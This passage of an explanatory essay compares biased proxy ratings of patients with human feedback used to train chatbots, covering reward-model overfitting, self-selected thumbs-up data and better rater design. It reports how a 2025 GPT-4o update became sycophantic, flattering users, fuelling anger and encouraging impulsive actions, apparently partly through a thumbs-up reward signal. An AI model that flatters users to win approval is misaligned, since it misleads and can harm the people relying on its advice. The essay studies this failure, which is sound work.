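
to that pair's penalty. This has no lower limit. A reward model flexible enough to treat the pair separately could keep reducing its penalty by scoring B further and further above A, even though only one person made the choice. The developer should therefore keep some direct ratings out of training and use them to check the result.

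### People who can't answer and people who don't

A random sample doesn't help with patients who have no chance of giving a direct rating. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 patients can't answer, and carers underrate them by 16 points instead of 8. The true average is then

$$60 + 0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 16 = 70.4$$

but a sample of patients who can answer still gives 68. A larger sample would only make that figure more precise. For the patients who can't answer, researchers can only extrapolate.

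Some patients could answer but don't, and if contented patients are more likely to return the form, the correction will be too large. Comparing carers' ratings of patients who replied with their ratings of patients who didn't will reveal only the differences that carers noticed. Chatbot users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also self-selected. Design-based supervised learning requires knowing how likely each user was to respond, and a developer doesn't know this.

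### When users reward the wrong answer

Direct ratings can also measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

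OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the problem. Users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. The trials were a kind of validation sample, but they had the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

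This account doesn't prove that thumbs-up ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used memory and fresher data, and called its explanation an early assessment. But the episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward agreement with a misconception because they hold it themselves.

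A user who presses thumbs-up after a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that he liked it. The error comes from treating that report as a rating of whether the advice was good for him. A developer who wants to know whether it was could ask him a week later, when he has seen the result.

### Better raters and better questions

Some of these errors are easier to avoid than to correct. A researcher studying depressed mothers should have each child rated by at least one person whose errors are unlikely to depend on the mother's mood, even if that person knows the child less well. A developer can assign annotators to prompts at random, so that lenient annotators don't end up with one topic and strict ones with another.

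Developers can also recruit raters with experience of the situation. For questions about a parent's driving, they might choose people who have cared for someone with dementia. In Li and colleagues' study of emotions, matching annotators to authors by age, gender and race brought only a small improvement. Matching by relevant experience could help more, but the study didn't test it.

The question should also specify whose viewpoint to give, since proxies who predicted the patient's answer generally came closer to it than those who gave their own view. For chatbot answers, asking separate questions, as Coyne suggests, would stop an annotator's liking for a sympathetic tone from determining how they rate the advice's correctness.

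The rater's own state may also affect answers less when questions are specific, as seemed to be the case in Arons and colleagues' study of carers. Del Bono and colleagues likewise recommend more objective measures based on observed behaviour. A clinic could ask a mother how many mornings this week her son cried before school, instead of whether he "often seems unhappy". Her mood would probably affect that answer less, but a boy who is unhappy and never cries would score zero.
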